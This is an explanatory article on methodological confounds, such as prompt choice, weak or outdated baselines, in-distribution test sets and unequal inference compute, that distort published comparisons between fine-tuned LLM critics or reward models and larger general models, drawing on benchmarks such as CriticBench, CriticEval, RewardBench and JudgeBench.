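# Benchmark confounds in comparing trained critics with large general models

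## The claim being tested and the benchmarks used to test it

Language models can act as critics of other language models' work. A critic takes a question and an answer as input and writes out what, if anything, is wrong with the answer. Researchers either fine-tune a fairly small model on examples of criticism, which gives a *trained critic*, or write instructions for a large *general model* that they have not fine-tuned for criticism. They often report that the trained critic does as well as the much larger general model, or better. The evidence is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of marking them.

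*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) makes one well-known claim of this kind. It tested 17 models on 3,825 answers to reasoning questions. Two of the models, Auto-J and UltraCM, were trained critics with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Auto-J scored 65.29 and UltraCM 61.11, while GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI, scored 51.44 when it had to write an analysis with its verdict. Lin and colleagues took this as proof that critique training works, and that it works at a smaller size. However, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5, so any figure for it is a guess.

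The claim matters to anyone deciding how to build an AI system that helps check AI output. If 13 billion parameters and the right training data are enough, a team can run its own critic cheaply. If not, the team has to pay for a bigger model, because a cheap critic will miss errors that nobody else is looking for. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that samples many answers and keeps the best one, which improves only as far as its checker can recognise the best answer.

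GPT-3.5 and the two critics are from 2023 and now outdated, but similar comparisons are still made with newer models. On the benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REWARDBENCH 2*, a trained model with 27 billion parameters scored half a point below Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and just above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) returns to the practical question by comparing small, locally run judges with human ratings, on the ground that the best-known earlier studies do not establish whether such models judge as reliably as large ones.

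### How each kind of critic is made

A critic is trained on triples of a question, an answer and a judgement of that answer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on these triples, making it more likely to output the judgement when given the question and answer. The judgements come from people or from a stronger model, the *teacher model*, which is often GPT-4. Tan and colleagues list several critics built from these two sources, including Auto-J, which started from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, and JudgeLM, which started from the Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion.

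Some trained critics write no explanation. A *reward model* is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for an answer. Its training data consists of pairs in which somebody has marked one answer as better. If the model gives answer A the number a and answer B the number b, the standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the two into a probability that A is the better one:

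P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

With a = 2 and b = 1, the probability is 0.73. When A is labelled better, training lowers log(1 + exp(b − a)), which is 0.31 here and would be 1.31 if the two numbers were swapped. Training therefore widens the gap between the two numbers in favour of the answer labelled better. Reward models are used mainly to guide the training of chatbots, but they count as trained critics here because they judge answers and learn from judgements.

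A general model gets instructions instead. In their simplest prompt, Lin and colleagues give the model the question and the answer, and ask it to find problems and end with "correct" or "wrong" in double brackets so that a program can extract the verdict. In a second version, they also ask for an analysis. In a third, the *few-shot* version, they put worked examples of criticism before the question. Luo and colleagues tell the model to act as a schoolteacher marking a pupil's answer to a maths problem, and give it five worked examples. Their program searches the output for the final judgement and records "correct" in the rare cases where it finds none.

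### Verdicts, critiques and the ways of scoring them

In one problem from the benchmark of Luo and colleagues, Heather buys two packs of four razors. A pack costs $4, the second pack is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The task is to find the cost of each razor. The answer under review charges her for both packs and arrives at 75 cents. Google's PaLM 2, a general model, wrote that the answer ignores the free pack, that Heather pays $2 for eight razors, and that the answer is incorrect. The explanation is the *critique*, and the word "incorrect" is the *verdict*, the part that a machine can score.

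This was *pointwise* judging, in which the critic grades one answer on its own or marks it right or wrong. In *pairwise* judging, the critic would see the 75-cent answer next to a 25-cent answer and pick the better one.

Suppose a critic checks ten answers, five of which are wrong. It flags four as wrong and is right about three of them.

- *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. The critic caught three wrong answers and passed four good ones, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10.
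- *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong: 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
- *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the critic flagged: 3 out of 5, or 0.60.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), which comes to 0.67.

F1 does not directly count the good answers that a critic passes. A critic that flags all ten answers has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is also 0.67, although its accuracy is only 0.5.

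When a critic's verdict is a grade, researchers often report its *correlation* with human grades. They usually use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the grades. If people give three answers 2, 5 and 9 points and the critic gives them 4, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1 because the order is the same, even though none of the grades match. A critic that exactly reversed the order would have a correlation of −1.

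### What the benchmarks contain

**CriticBench** (Luo et al., 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". It has 3,234 items, half of them wrong answers. The questions come from existing sets of maths problems, programming tasks and factual questions that people tend to get wrong, and the answers come from PaLM 2. The answers are labelled automatically. A maths answer has to match the number in the answer key, and a program has to pass its tests. To keep the items hard, Luo and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and, for the maths and factual questions, chose wrong answers that gave the most common wrong result. They also looked for questions on which the right result and the most common wrong one appeared about equally often. The score is the accuracy of the verdict, averaged over eight runs, and does not count the critique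 itself.

**CriticBench (Lin et al., 2024)** shares its name with another benchmark but has different contents. Its questions come from 15 datasets in five areas (maths, common sense, symbolic reasoning, code and simple algorithms), and eight models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna families wrote the answers. To label them, a program compared each answer with the key, GPT-4 assessed it again, and people settled the disagreements. For example, one answer to a question about yo-yo production ends with "C) 120", although option C is 36 minutes. The program matched the letter C and marked the answer correct, while GPT-4 and the human reviewer marked it wrong. The score is F1 on detecting wrong answers, which make up 51.63% of the total. Lin and colleagues also had the models correct the answers and scored the corrections separately.

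*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark originally called CriticBench, a name two other benchmarks share. It tests four skills across nine tasks, ranging from translation to code. The critic must grade a single answer, compare two answers, correct an answer, and assess someone else's critique. CriticEval scores grades by their Spearman correlation with human grades, multiplied by 100. A comparison counts only if the critic judges the pair correctly in both orders. A correction counts if it reaches the known answer in maths or passes the tests in code. GPT-4 also scores the written critiques from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a *reference critique*, which GPT-4 drafted and people revised, and which is set at 8 points on the scale.

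*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) collects 2,985 prompts in four sections, each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A typical code item pairs a correct program with the same program containing a bug. The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct if the better one scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. The labels come from several sources. In one chat subset, the answer from GPT-4 Turbo is labelled better than the one from Alpaca, a far weaker model, though people verified the pairs. A fifth section, at half weight, reuses older collections of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some such collections at 60 to 70% accuracy because the people who labelled them disagreed with each other.

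In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues replaced the pair of answers with four, only one of them right, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. They took most of the 1,865 prompts from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Each of the six domains has its own source of labels. Two language models have to agree on the labels for factual accuracy, a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), and a person confirms maths labels proposed by a majority vote among sampled answers. The sixth domain has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers over others.

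**MT-Bench human agreement.** MT-Bench is a set of conversations for ranking chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had human experts choose between the chatbots' answers, and those votes are now used to test critics. A critic's score is how often it picks the same answer as a person. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The score depends a good deal on which chatbots are paired, since GPT-4's agreement rose from 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

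Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench so that style would not reveal which answer in a pair is correct. They had a single model, GPT-4o, answer hard questions repeatedly, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The benchmark has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, covering general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and code (42). The labels come from the source datasets' answer keys and test programs, after filtering out errors that were only in formatting. The critic sees each pair in both orders and scores if it picks the correct answer twice, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues compare the results with a guessing rate of 50%, which is right for a guesser who keeps the same answer when the order changes. Guessing independently in each order would score 25%, and always picking the first answer would score 0%.

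Developers of trained critics often publish a test set with the critic. Lan and colleagues list three such sets, with 352 written critiques for Shepherd, 232 for Auto-J and 450 for UltraFeedback, the dataset behind UltraCM. In all three, GPT-4 grades the critiques without a reference critique. Auto-J's developers also report accuracy.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Reference shown? | Score |
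|---|---|---|---|
| CriticBench of Luo and colleagues | Answer keys and program tests | No; the maths prompt tells the critic that it has none | Accuracy of the verdict |
| CriticBench of Lin and colleagues | Matching by program, then GPT-4, then people | No | F1 on wrong answers |
| CriticEval | People, with GPT-4 as assistant | Reference critique: to the GPT-4 grader, and to the critic when it assesses a critique | Correlation, two-order accuracy, pass rate, GPT-4's grade |
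| RewardBench | Varies by subset; people verified the pairs | No | Accuracy, one of two |
| RewardBench 2 | Varies by domain: models, programs, people | No | Accuracy, one of four; a special score for ties |
| MT-Bench agreement | Votes of human experts | Depends on the critic's prompt | Agreement with people |
| JudgeBench | Answer keys and program tests | No; one of the prompts has the critic write its own answer first | Two-order accuracy |
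| Critics' own test sets | GPT-4 grades the critique | No reference critique for the grader | GPT-4's grade; for Auto-J also accuracy |

### From a score to an ability

None of these benchmarks measures directly whether critique training can replace scale. To get from "the trained critic scored higher" to "critique training can do the work of a larger model", one has to assume four things:

1. The score measures critique ability.
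2. It measures that ability equally well for the trained critic and for the general model.
3. The general model was shown at its best.
4. Critique training is the only relevant difference between the two.

A *confound* is a difference between the trained critic and the general model, other than the one under study, that can produce the result. It invalidates one of the assumptions behind the comparison, so the score no longer supports the claim, whichever model scored higher, though the claim may still be true.

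The assumption that the score measures critique ability fails if a model can raise its score without getting better at finding flaws. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, 51.63% of the answers are wrong, so a rule that calls every answer wrong has a precision of 0.5163, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 68.1, which is higher than either of the 13-billion-parameter critics scored. This does not show that the critics were flagging answers blindly, but a readiness to say "wrong" can raise a model's score on this benchmark, and two models may differ in that readiness for reasons that have little to do with skill. Luo and colleagues count only the verdict and ignore the model's analysis, arguing that sound reasoning and right final answers went together in earlier work. That is plausible on average, but a critic that reaches the right verdict through a mistaken objection gets full marks.

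A benchmark flaw distorts the comparison between a trained critic and a general model only if it affects their scores unequally. Tan and colleagues measured one such effect in JudgeBench. GPT-4o had written all the answers, and they suspected that this made the pairs unfairly hard for GPT-4o as a judge, so they built a second set with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's accuracy was also lower on Claude's pairs, at 53.9% compared with 56.6% on its own, so Claude's pairs seem somewhat harder in general, but that explains only a small part of Claude's drop. A trained critic therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from its training when it is compared with the model that wrote the test answers. It can also have an unfair advantage if the test items came from the same process as its training data, or if its teacher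 wrote the labels.

The assumption that the general model was at its best is the easiest to break by accident. The trained critic uses an input format that its makers chose for it, while the general model gets whatever prompt the experimenters wrote. Using a poor prompt or an old model lowers the general model's score and so favours the trained critic. Malik and colleagues partly guarded against this by trying two prompts on each general model, one asking for the best of the four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reporting the better result.

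The remaining assumption is that critique training is the only relevant difference between the models. Auto-J and GPT-3.5 also differ in their makers, original training data and general fine-tuning, and in size by an unknown amount. Any of these differences could move the score in either direction. A cleaner comparison stays within one family of models. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues report 40.86% for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 52.29% for the version with 70 billion, neither of them trained as a critic. Skywork's critic, fine-tuned from the 8-billion version, scored 53.43%, which is four more correct pairs out of 350 than the 70-billion version. The untrained models' figures come from a single fixed prompt, so even this comparison assumes that the prompt drew out their best performance.

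## Which general model is the baseline, and how it is prompted

Lin and colleagues ran the chat models on CriticBench with each of their three prompts, so GPT-3.5 has three scores. The lowest, 51.44, is the one that both trained critics beat in 2024. Those critics, Auto-J (65.29) and UltraCM (61.11), each have a single score, which came from their own output format.

| General model | Verdict only | Analysis and verdict | Worked examples |
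|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 58.41 | 42.87 | 47.79 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 60.47 | 46.81 | 42.31 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 |

Both critics therefore beat GPT-3.5 with two of the three prompts, though one of UltraCM's leads is only 1.23 points. Llama 2 70B likewise beats both critics when it gives only a verdict and loses to both with the other two prompts. GPT-4 beats both critics with every prompt. A reader who saw only GPT-4's row would conclude that critique training at 13 billion parameters falls well short of a strong general model.

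Calling every answer wrong would score 68.1, so GPT-3.5's 69.94 does not make it the better critic either. The three scores show that a 14-point lead for Auto-J can become a 5-point deficit without any change to either model.

Comparing the critics with GPT-3.5's worst score favours the critics, while using its best score slightly favours GPT-3.5, because the best of three results is partly luck. The second bias is small here because, with 3,825 answers, chance moves a score by about one point, whereas GPT-3.5's scores differ by up to 18.5 points. Choosing the prompts for both GPT-3.5 and the trained critic on a separate set of items would avoid these biases. The results don't show whether Auto-J's scores would vary as much across three prompts, or whether it would simply fail on an unfamiliar one.

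### How a prompt moves the score

Vicuna-13B shows how the prompt does this. When it gave only a verdict, it flagged 22.04% of the answers as wrong. When it also had to write an analysis, it flagged 4.8%. In fact 51.63% were wrong. F1 can be written in terms of the number of correct flags c, the number of flags f and the number of wrong answers w:

F1 = 2c / (f + w)

If all 4.8 flags per 100 answers had been correct, F1 would have been 2 × 4.8 / (4.8 + 51.63), or 17.0 on the benchmark's scale of 100. If F1 is computed over all the answers together, the same formula gives the number of correct flags behind each of Vicuna's scores. About 15.1 of the 22.04 flags were correct when F1 was 40.99, and about 3.3 of the 4.8 when it was 11.84, so roughly 69% were correct in both cases. Changing the prompt reduced the number of flags and lowered the score by 29 points, but it hardly changed the share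 of flags that were correct.

Lin and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little training on critique tasks and struggled without clear examples. That would be a real weakness that critique training could fix. However, their prompt that asks for an analysis also requires output in JSON, a strict data format, so a drop in the score could come from the analysis, the format or both. Both prompts without examples also tell the model to "Review your previous answer", although the answers came from a fixed collection written by eight models. The prompt with examples says "the above answer" instead. If a model is more lenient towards answers presented as its own, the words "your previous answer" lower its flag rate, and the trained critics may never have been given that wording.

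No single prompt style is best for every model. Lin and colleagues write that worked examples are "always the better choice", but GPT-3.5 and all three Llama 2 chat models scored higher on criticism with the verdict-only prompt. Lan and colleagues found that examples hurt performance on CriticEval. The correlation between InternLM2-20B's grades and human grades fell from 69.86 without examples to 66.26 with one and 61.72 with five. A small Llama 3 chat model's correlation fell from 61.34 to 50.11. Lan and colleagues suggest that the examples interfere with understanding the answer under review. An experimenter who uses one benchmark's recommended prompt on the other could unintentionally lower the general model's score.

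### Llama 2 as the general model in CriticEval

On CriticEval, the choice of general model matters more than the prompt. In their 2024 paper, Lan and colleagues write that critics fine-tuned from the 13-billion version of Llama 2 "significantly outperform" the 70-billion chat version. These are their results for assessing a single answer:

| Model | Parameters | Critique training | GPT-4's grade for the critique (1–10) | Correlation with human grades (×100) |
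|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 13 billion | No | 3.70 | 30.61 |
| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | No | 4.12 | 32.79 |
| Auto-J | 13 billion | Yes | 4.21 | 36.05 |
| UltraCM | 13 billion | Yes | 4.12 | 21.51 |
| TigerScore | 13 billion | Yes | 3.31 | 17.87 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | No | 5.20 | 49.09 |

Auto-J narrowly leads the 70-billion-parameter model on both measures. UltraCM ties with it on the written critiques and loses on the grades. TigerScore loses on both, and even scores below the untrained 13-billion-parameter model. The paper's p-values test whether a model's correlation differs from zero, not whether one model is better than another, so "significantly" is too strong a word for these differences.

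InternLM2, a general model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, beats all three trained critics on both measures despite having about half as many parameters. If InternLM2 were the baseline, the same results would suggest that critique training cannot make up for a weaker starting model.

The evidence for the critics is better on pairs of answers, which Lan and colleagues report in an appendix. Auto-J picked the better answer in both presentation orders for 49.33% of the pairs and UltraCM for 38.00%, compared with 40.67% for GPT-3.5, 23.78% for InternLM2-7B and 21.11% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Auto-J also beat every other openly available general model on the list, including some with about 70 billion parameters. A team that needed to compare answers rather than grade them one at a time would have had good reason to choose Auto-J over those models.

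CriticEval also has a development set covering the same nine tasks. Auto-J and UltraCM both clearly lead the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on this set, but mainly because the Llama model's scores drop sharply. Its correlation with human grades falls from 32.79 on the test set to 7.01, and GPT-4's grade for its critiques falls from 4.12 to 2.70. It scores below the 13-billion-parameter version, whose score on pairs is exactly zero. A model gets exactly zero if it always picks the same position or if the program cannot read its verdicts. Output problems are therefore a more likely cause of the low scores than poor judgement, so a wide lead over this model is weak evidence about the effect of critique training.

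The choice of baseline has the same effect on the comparison for the paper's reward models. Lan and colleagues report that UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, significantly outperforms GPT-3.5. When grading single answers, UltraRM leads by only 52.33 to 51.44 on one set, and GPT-3.5 leads by 61.47 to 48.47 on the development set. When comparing pairs, UltraRM leads by more on both sets (54.67 to 40.67, and 53.11 to 36.44). GPT-4 Turbo beats UltraRM on both tasks in both sets.

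### Base model, size and year

The result of a comparison such as Auto-J with InternLM2 depends on critique training, but also on which *base model* the critic's developers fine-tuned, how large it was, and when they chose it. Better models of the same size came out later. Meta released Llama 2, Auto-J's base model, in July 2023, and InternLM2 followed in January 2024.

CriticEval allows a rough estimate of how much the baseline's size and family matter. In the Llama 2 family, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raises the correlation with human grades by only 2.2 points. In Alibaba's Qwen family, going from 14 to 72 billion raises it by 28.3 points, from 14.32 to 42.64. Among general models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlation is −8.09 for Qwen, 20.81 for Llama 2, 43.66 for Mistral and 49.09 for InternLM2. The choice of family can thus change the correlation by 57 points,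 while critique training put Auto-J 5.4 points above the untrained Llama 2 of the same size. Newer models are not always better critics, since the 7-billion Qwen model came out after Llama 2 but scored lower.

This makes the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a poor baseline for judging the effect of scale. If a model gains almost nothing at a task from five times as many parameters, the smaller version needs very little training to match the larger one. An old or weak baseline family favours the trained critic, while a newer general model has an advantage that comes partly from progress in data and methods that the critic's makers could also have used if they had started a few months later.

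### One model with and without critique training

A comparison within one model family is cleaner still if it tests both a small and a large model, each with and without critique training. The untrained small model is the baseline for measuring how much training and size each improve the score. For training to replace scale, the trained small model has to score at least as high as the untrained large one. Comparing the two trained models shows whether the larger one keeps its advantage when both get the same training.

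The older benchmarks contain parts of this design. Auto-J's base model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, scored at most 58.41 on CriticBench. Auto-J scored 6.9 points higher than that, and 2.3 points below the best score of the 70-billion-parameter version. By this measure, critique training closed about three quarters of the gap between the two Llama models. This is a more modest claim than that Auto-J beats GPT-3.5, but it is better supported. The comparison still uses the Llama models' best prompts but only a single format for Auto-J.

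*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full design. It used reinforcement learning to train judges from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict on two answers, and gets a reward if the verdict is correct. In one version, it gets the reward only if its verdict is correct whichever answer comes first. The judges did not learn by imitating a teacher model's judgements. The 22,000 training pairs were built so that the better answer was known in advance. In the maths pairs, for example, the worse answer did not reach the known solution.

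| Benchmark | 8B | 8B, trained | 70B | 70B, trained | Share of the size gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 41% |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 41% |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 102% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 | 125% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 60% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 | 82% |

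PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part with people's votes between chatbots and another with pairs of answers to problems with known solutions. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content and ignore style. FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge can check that an answer follows several instructions at once. The last column of the table is (s′ − s) / (L − s).

Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model on all six measures, an effect that the choice of base model cannot explain. The trained 8-billion model beat the untrained 70-billion model on two measures, narrowly on RewardBench and more clearly on RM-Bench, but trailed it on the other four. When both models received the same training, the 70-billion model led by 6 to 21 points, so size still mattered a great deal.

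Two details weaken even this comparison. The larger model has an advantage because Llama 3.3 is a later release than Llama 3.1. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to select their final models, which favours the trained judges on that benchmark.

The untrained model's scores also depend on how it is run. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues reported 40.86% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while Whitehouse and colleagues report 32.3%. The difference may be partly due to scoring, since Tan and colleagues treat ties more leniently. But if 40.86% is closer to what the model can do, training improves its JudgeBench score by only about 1 point, not 9.7.

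### Critics and general models that reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained many general models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This complicates the comparison because the newer trained critics also learn to reason at length, and some of their gain could come from that reasoning rather than from learning to judge.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tested Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples from its large model R1. These models had learned to reason at length but had no training as judges. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.3, so general reasoning training alone accounted for 15.3 of the 19.4 points that the trained judge gained. On RewardBench it accounted for only 4.2 of 16.2, and on JudgeBench the score fell slightly. Training as a judge therefore improves scores beyond what general reasoning training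 does, but how much varies widely between benchmarks.

The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama beats the trained 8-billion-parameter judge on all six measures. It leads by 1.2 points on RewardBench and 7.4 on RM-Bench, the two benchmarks on which the small judge had beaten the ordinary 70-billion model. So critique training made up for the judge's smaller size only when the large model had not been trained to reason at length.

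Whitehouse and colleagues report mixed results for their 70-billion-parameter judge against the strongest reasoning models available to them. It beats OpenAI's o1-mini on five measures and loses on JudgeBench, 60.0 to 64.2. It loses to R1 on five measures and wins only on RewardBench, 93.3 to 90.6. They conclude that their judge is better than R1 where there is no checkable right answer, citing RewardBench's sections on difficult chat and safety. But R1 leads on PPE's human votes, 68.0 to 66.3, which does not fit that conclusion. When the paper appeared in May 2025, R1 was four months old and o1-mini was eight months old.

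*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, compares its trained critics with older general models. The critics have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most started from Qwen 2.5 models. The best averages 81.5 over the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The general models in the main comparison are GPT-4o (77.7), Gemini 1.5 Pro (73.3), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (72.8) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (71.9). None of these was built to reason at length, and the newest, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, was nine months old when the paper came out.

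The comparison leaves out the models that taught these critics to reason. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained their critics on explanations of why one answer was better, written by a stronger model "like o3 or Claude-3-7-sonnet". Anyone choosing between the critic and its teacher would want the teacher's score. The J1 paper's scores for DeepSeek's R1 give some idea of how a reasoning model might have done. R1 scores 88.6 on RM-Bench, where the best of Chen and colleagues' critics scores 83.9, and 90.6 on RewardBench, about level with their best score of 91.4. The two teams ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little. Still, the critic's average lead of nearly 4 points over GPT-4o does not show that it would beat a large reasoning model.

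The prompts differ too. Chen and colleagues instruct their critic to decide first whether the question calls for reasoning. If it does, the critic solves the problem itself before judging the answers. If not, it writes its own marking criteria. A general model might also do better with these instructions, but where Chen and colleagues could not run a competing model themselves, they copied its score from a technical report or a leaderboard, which cannot show whether it would. Using older baselines, baselines without long reasoning and copied scores all tend to favour the trained critic. Even so, GPT-4o scored 73.8 on RMB, ahead of all these critics, the best of which scored 73.0.

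Both comparisons are more than a year old. They are evidence about how well critique training worked in early 2025, but a claim that a trained critic beats today's large general models would require new scores for those models.

### Equal inference compute

A small critic can use more inference compute than a large model if it writes much more text. *Inference compute* is the computation a model does to produce its output, excluding training. For ordinary models, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the length of the text. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes nine times as much as one with 70 billion therefore uses slightly more compute.

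Developers can also have a critic judge the same pair many times and take the majority verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues collected 32 judgements per pair, which raised their 8-billion-parameter judge's overall PPE score from 59.8 to 61.3. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was not trained as a judge, scored 65.8 in a single pass. If the outputs are about equally long, the small judge used about 3.7 times as much compute (32 × 8 / 70) as the large model and still scored 4.5 points lower. On PPE's maths problems alone, the small judge with repeated judgements beat the large model by 76.6 to 73.1, but the small judge's training data contained problems from the same maths dataset.

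The trained judge used more compute in this comparison and still lost, which is fairly strong evidence that training plus repetition did not replace scale on PPE as a whole. When a critic with many samples beats a general model with one, the extra compute could be the whole explanation. A fair test would give both models the same compute budget and let each use it in the way that works best for that model. For the general model, that might mean more samples, longer reasoning or neither, since GPT-3.5 did best on CriticBench when it wrote least.

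Parameter count can also be a poor guide to compute. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token it produces. It therefore does less computation per token than a 70-billion-parameter judge that uses all its parameters, although it needs enough memory for the whole model and tends to write at length.

### The case for a fixed prompt and for counting cost

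Defenders of the simpler comparisons can reply that a fixed prompt reflects ordinary use, since most users write one set of instructions and never test alternatives. If GPT-3.5 does badly when asked for an analysis in JSON, a developer who needs JSON gets a bad critic, even if the model could do better with a different prompt. A trained critic that works reliably in one known format has a practical advantage, and it is reasonable for a benchmark to count that advantage.

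This is a good argument that a trained critic is easier to use well, but the comparison then has to use prompts that real users write. It does not support the claim that a 13-billion-parameter model with critique training matches a larger model's judgement, because better instructions may draw better judgement from the larger model at almost no cost. Lan and colleagues put the cost of evaluating a model on both sets of CriticEval at about $23, so a team that can afford to train a critic can also afford to try several prompts.

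Cost is a stronger reason to prefer a trained critic. A critic only needs to tie with a model five times its size, since it then does the same job with about a fifth of the compute if it writes no more. Auto-J's narrow lead over the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was therefore worth having even if it was not significant. But someone trying to save money would first consider the best small general model available, rather than an old 70-billion-parameter one, so the comparison should include that small model. In early 2024, InternLM2-7B was cheaper to run than Auto-J and better at grading single answers. Auto-J scored twice as high as InternLM2-7B at choosing between two answers, which could justify its higher running cost for that task.

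## Test sets made in the same way as the training data

A trained critic can beat even a well-chosen, well-prompted general model because the test resembles the critic's training data. Developers often collect questions, answers and judgements, train the critic on most of them and test it on the rest. Such a test is *in-distribution*, meaning that its items are new to the critic but come from the same process as the training data. This differs from *leakage*, in which test items or close copies of them appear in the training data. Removing these items prevents leakage, but the critic keeps its advantage over a general model that has never seen data of this kind.

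*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to grade single answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric that defines each grade. For the training data, GPT-4 expanded 50 hand-written rubrics into 1,000, wrote 20,000 instructions to go with them, and wrote five answers to each instruction, one meant to deserve each grade. Kim and colleagues made the test set, Feedback Bench, by the same procedure. Part of it reuses the training rubrics with new instructions, and the rest uses 50 new rubrics.

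Prometheus has several advantages on Feedback Bench even though it saw none of the items in training. The instructions are long and detailed, as in training, whereas other benchmarks have short questions such as "Can you explain about quantum mechanics?" GPT-4 wrote the answers in both the training data and the test set, and was prompted in the same way. Training included 20,000 examples of each grade, so Prometheus has had plenty of practice recognising, for example, an answer that GPT-4 wrote to deserve a 2. The wording of the evaluation prompt is also familiar from training. A general model has to infer all of this from the prompt.

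Prometheus's grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.861 with the answer key on the familiar rubrics and 0.860 on the new ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line. Changing the rubrics alone was evidently not enough to make the test unfamiliar. GPT-4's correlations were lower, at 0.742 and 0.743, even though it had written the answers, because the key records the grade each answer was meant to earn, not the grade GPT-4 gives when it reads the answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "it's natural to beat GPT-4 on a similar distribution test set".

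### Four trained critics on each other's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four trained critics from 2023 on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade a single answer, and Auto-J to do both.

| Model | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Auto-J's test (agreement) | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
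|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 82.39 | 68.17 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 66.44 | 68.97 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 77.79 | 72.17 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | 24.58 | 29.03 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.24 | 45.25 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.57 | 64.36 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24 | 75.78 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

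Of the four trained critics, only Prometheus clearly surpasses GPT-4 on its own test, although the paper's abstract mentions that trained critics can do so. GPT-4 is more accurate than the other three on their own tests, though JudgeLM has a negligible lead in F1 on its test (72.97 to 72.83). Auto-J also beats PandaLM by 3.2 points on PandaLM's test.

An in-distribution test narrows a trained critic's gap to GPT-4. JudgeLM is 1.9 points behind GPT-4 on its own test, but 7.6 and 11.6 points behind on the other two pairwise tests. PandaLM's gap grows from 6.8 points to 17.8 and 16.9, while Auto-J's grows only from 3.3 points to 6.5 and 3.6. A developer who publishes only the result on the critic's own test therefore reports its smallest gap, which for PandaLM is more than 10 points smaller than on either of the other tests.

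Huang and colleagues list GPT-4's score of 0.742 on Prometheus's test under the November 2023 version, but the Prometheus paper gives the same figure for the June version, so they seem to have copied it. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) later reported 0.753 for the November version in *Prometheus 2*, which still leaves Prometheus well ahead.

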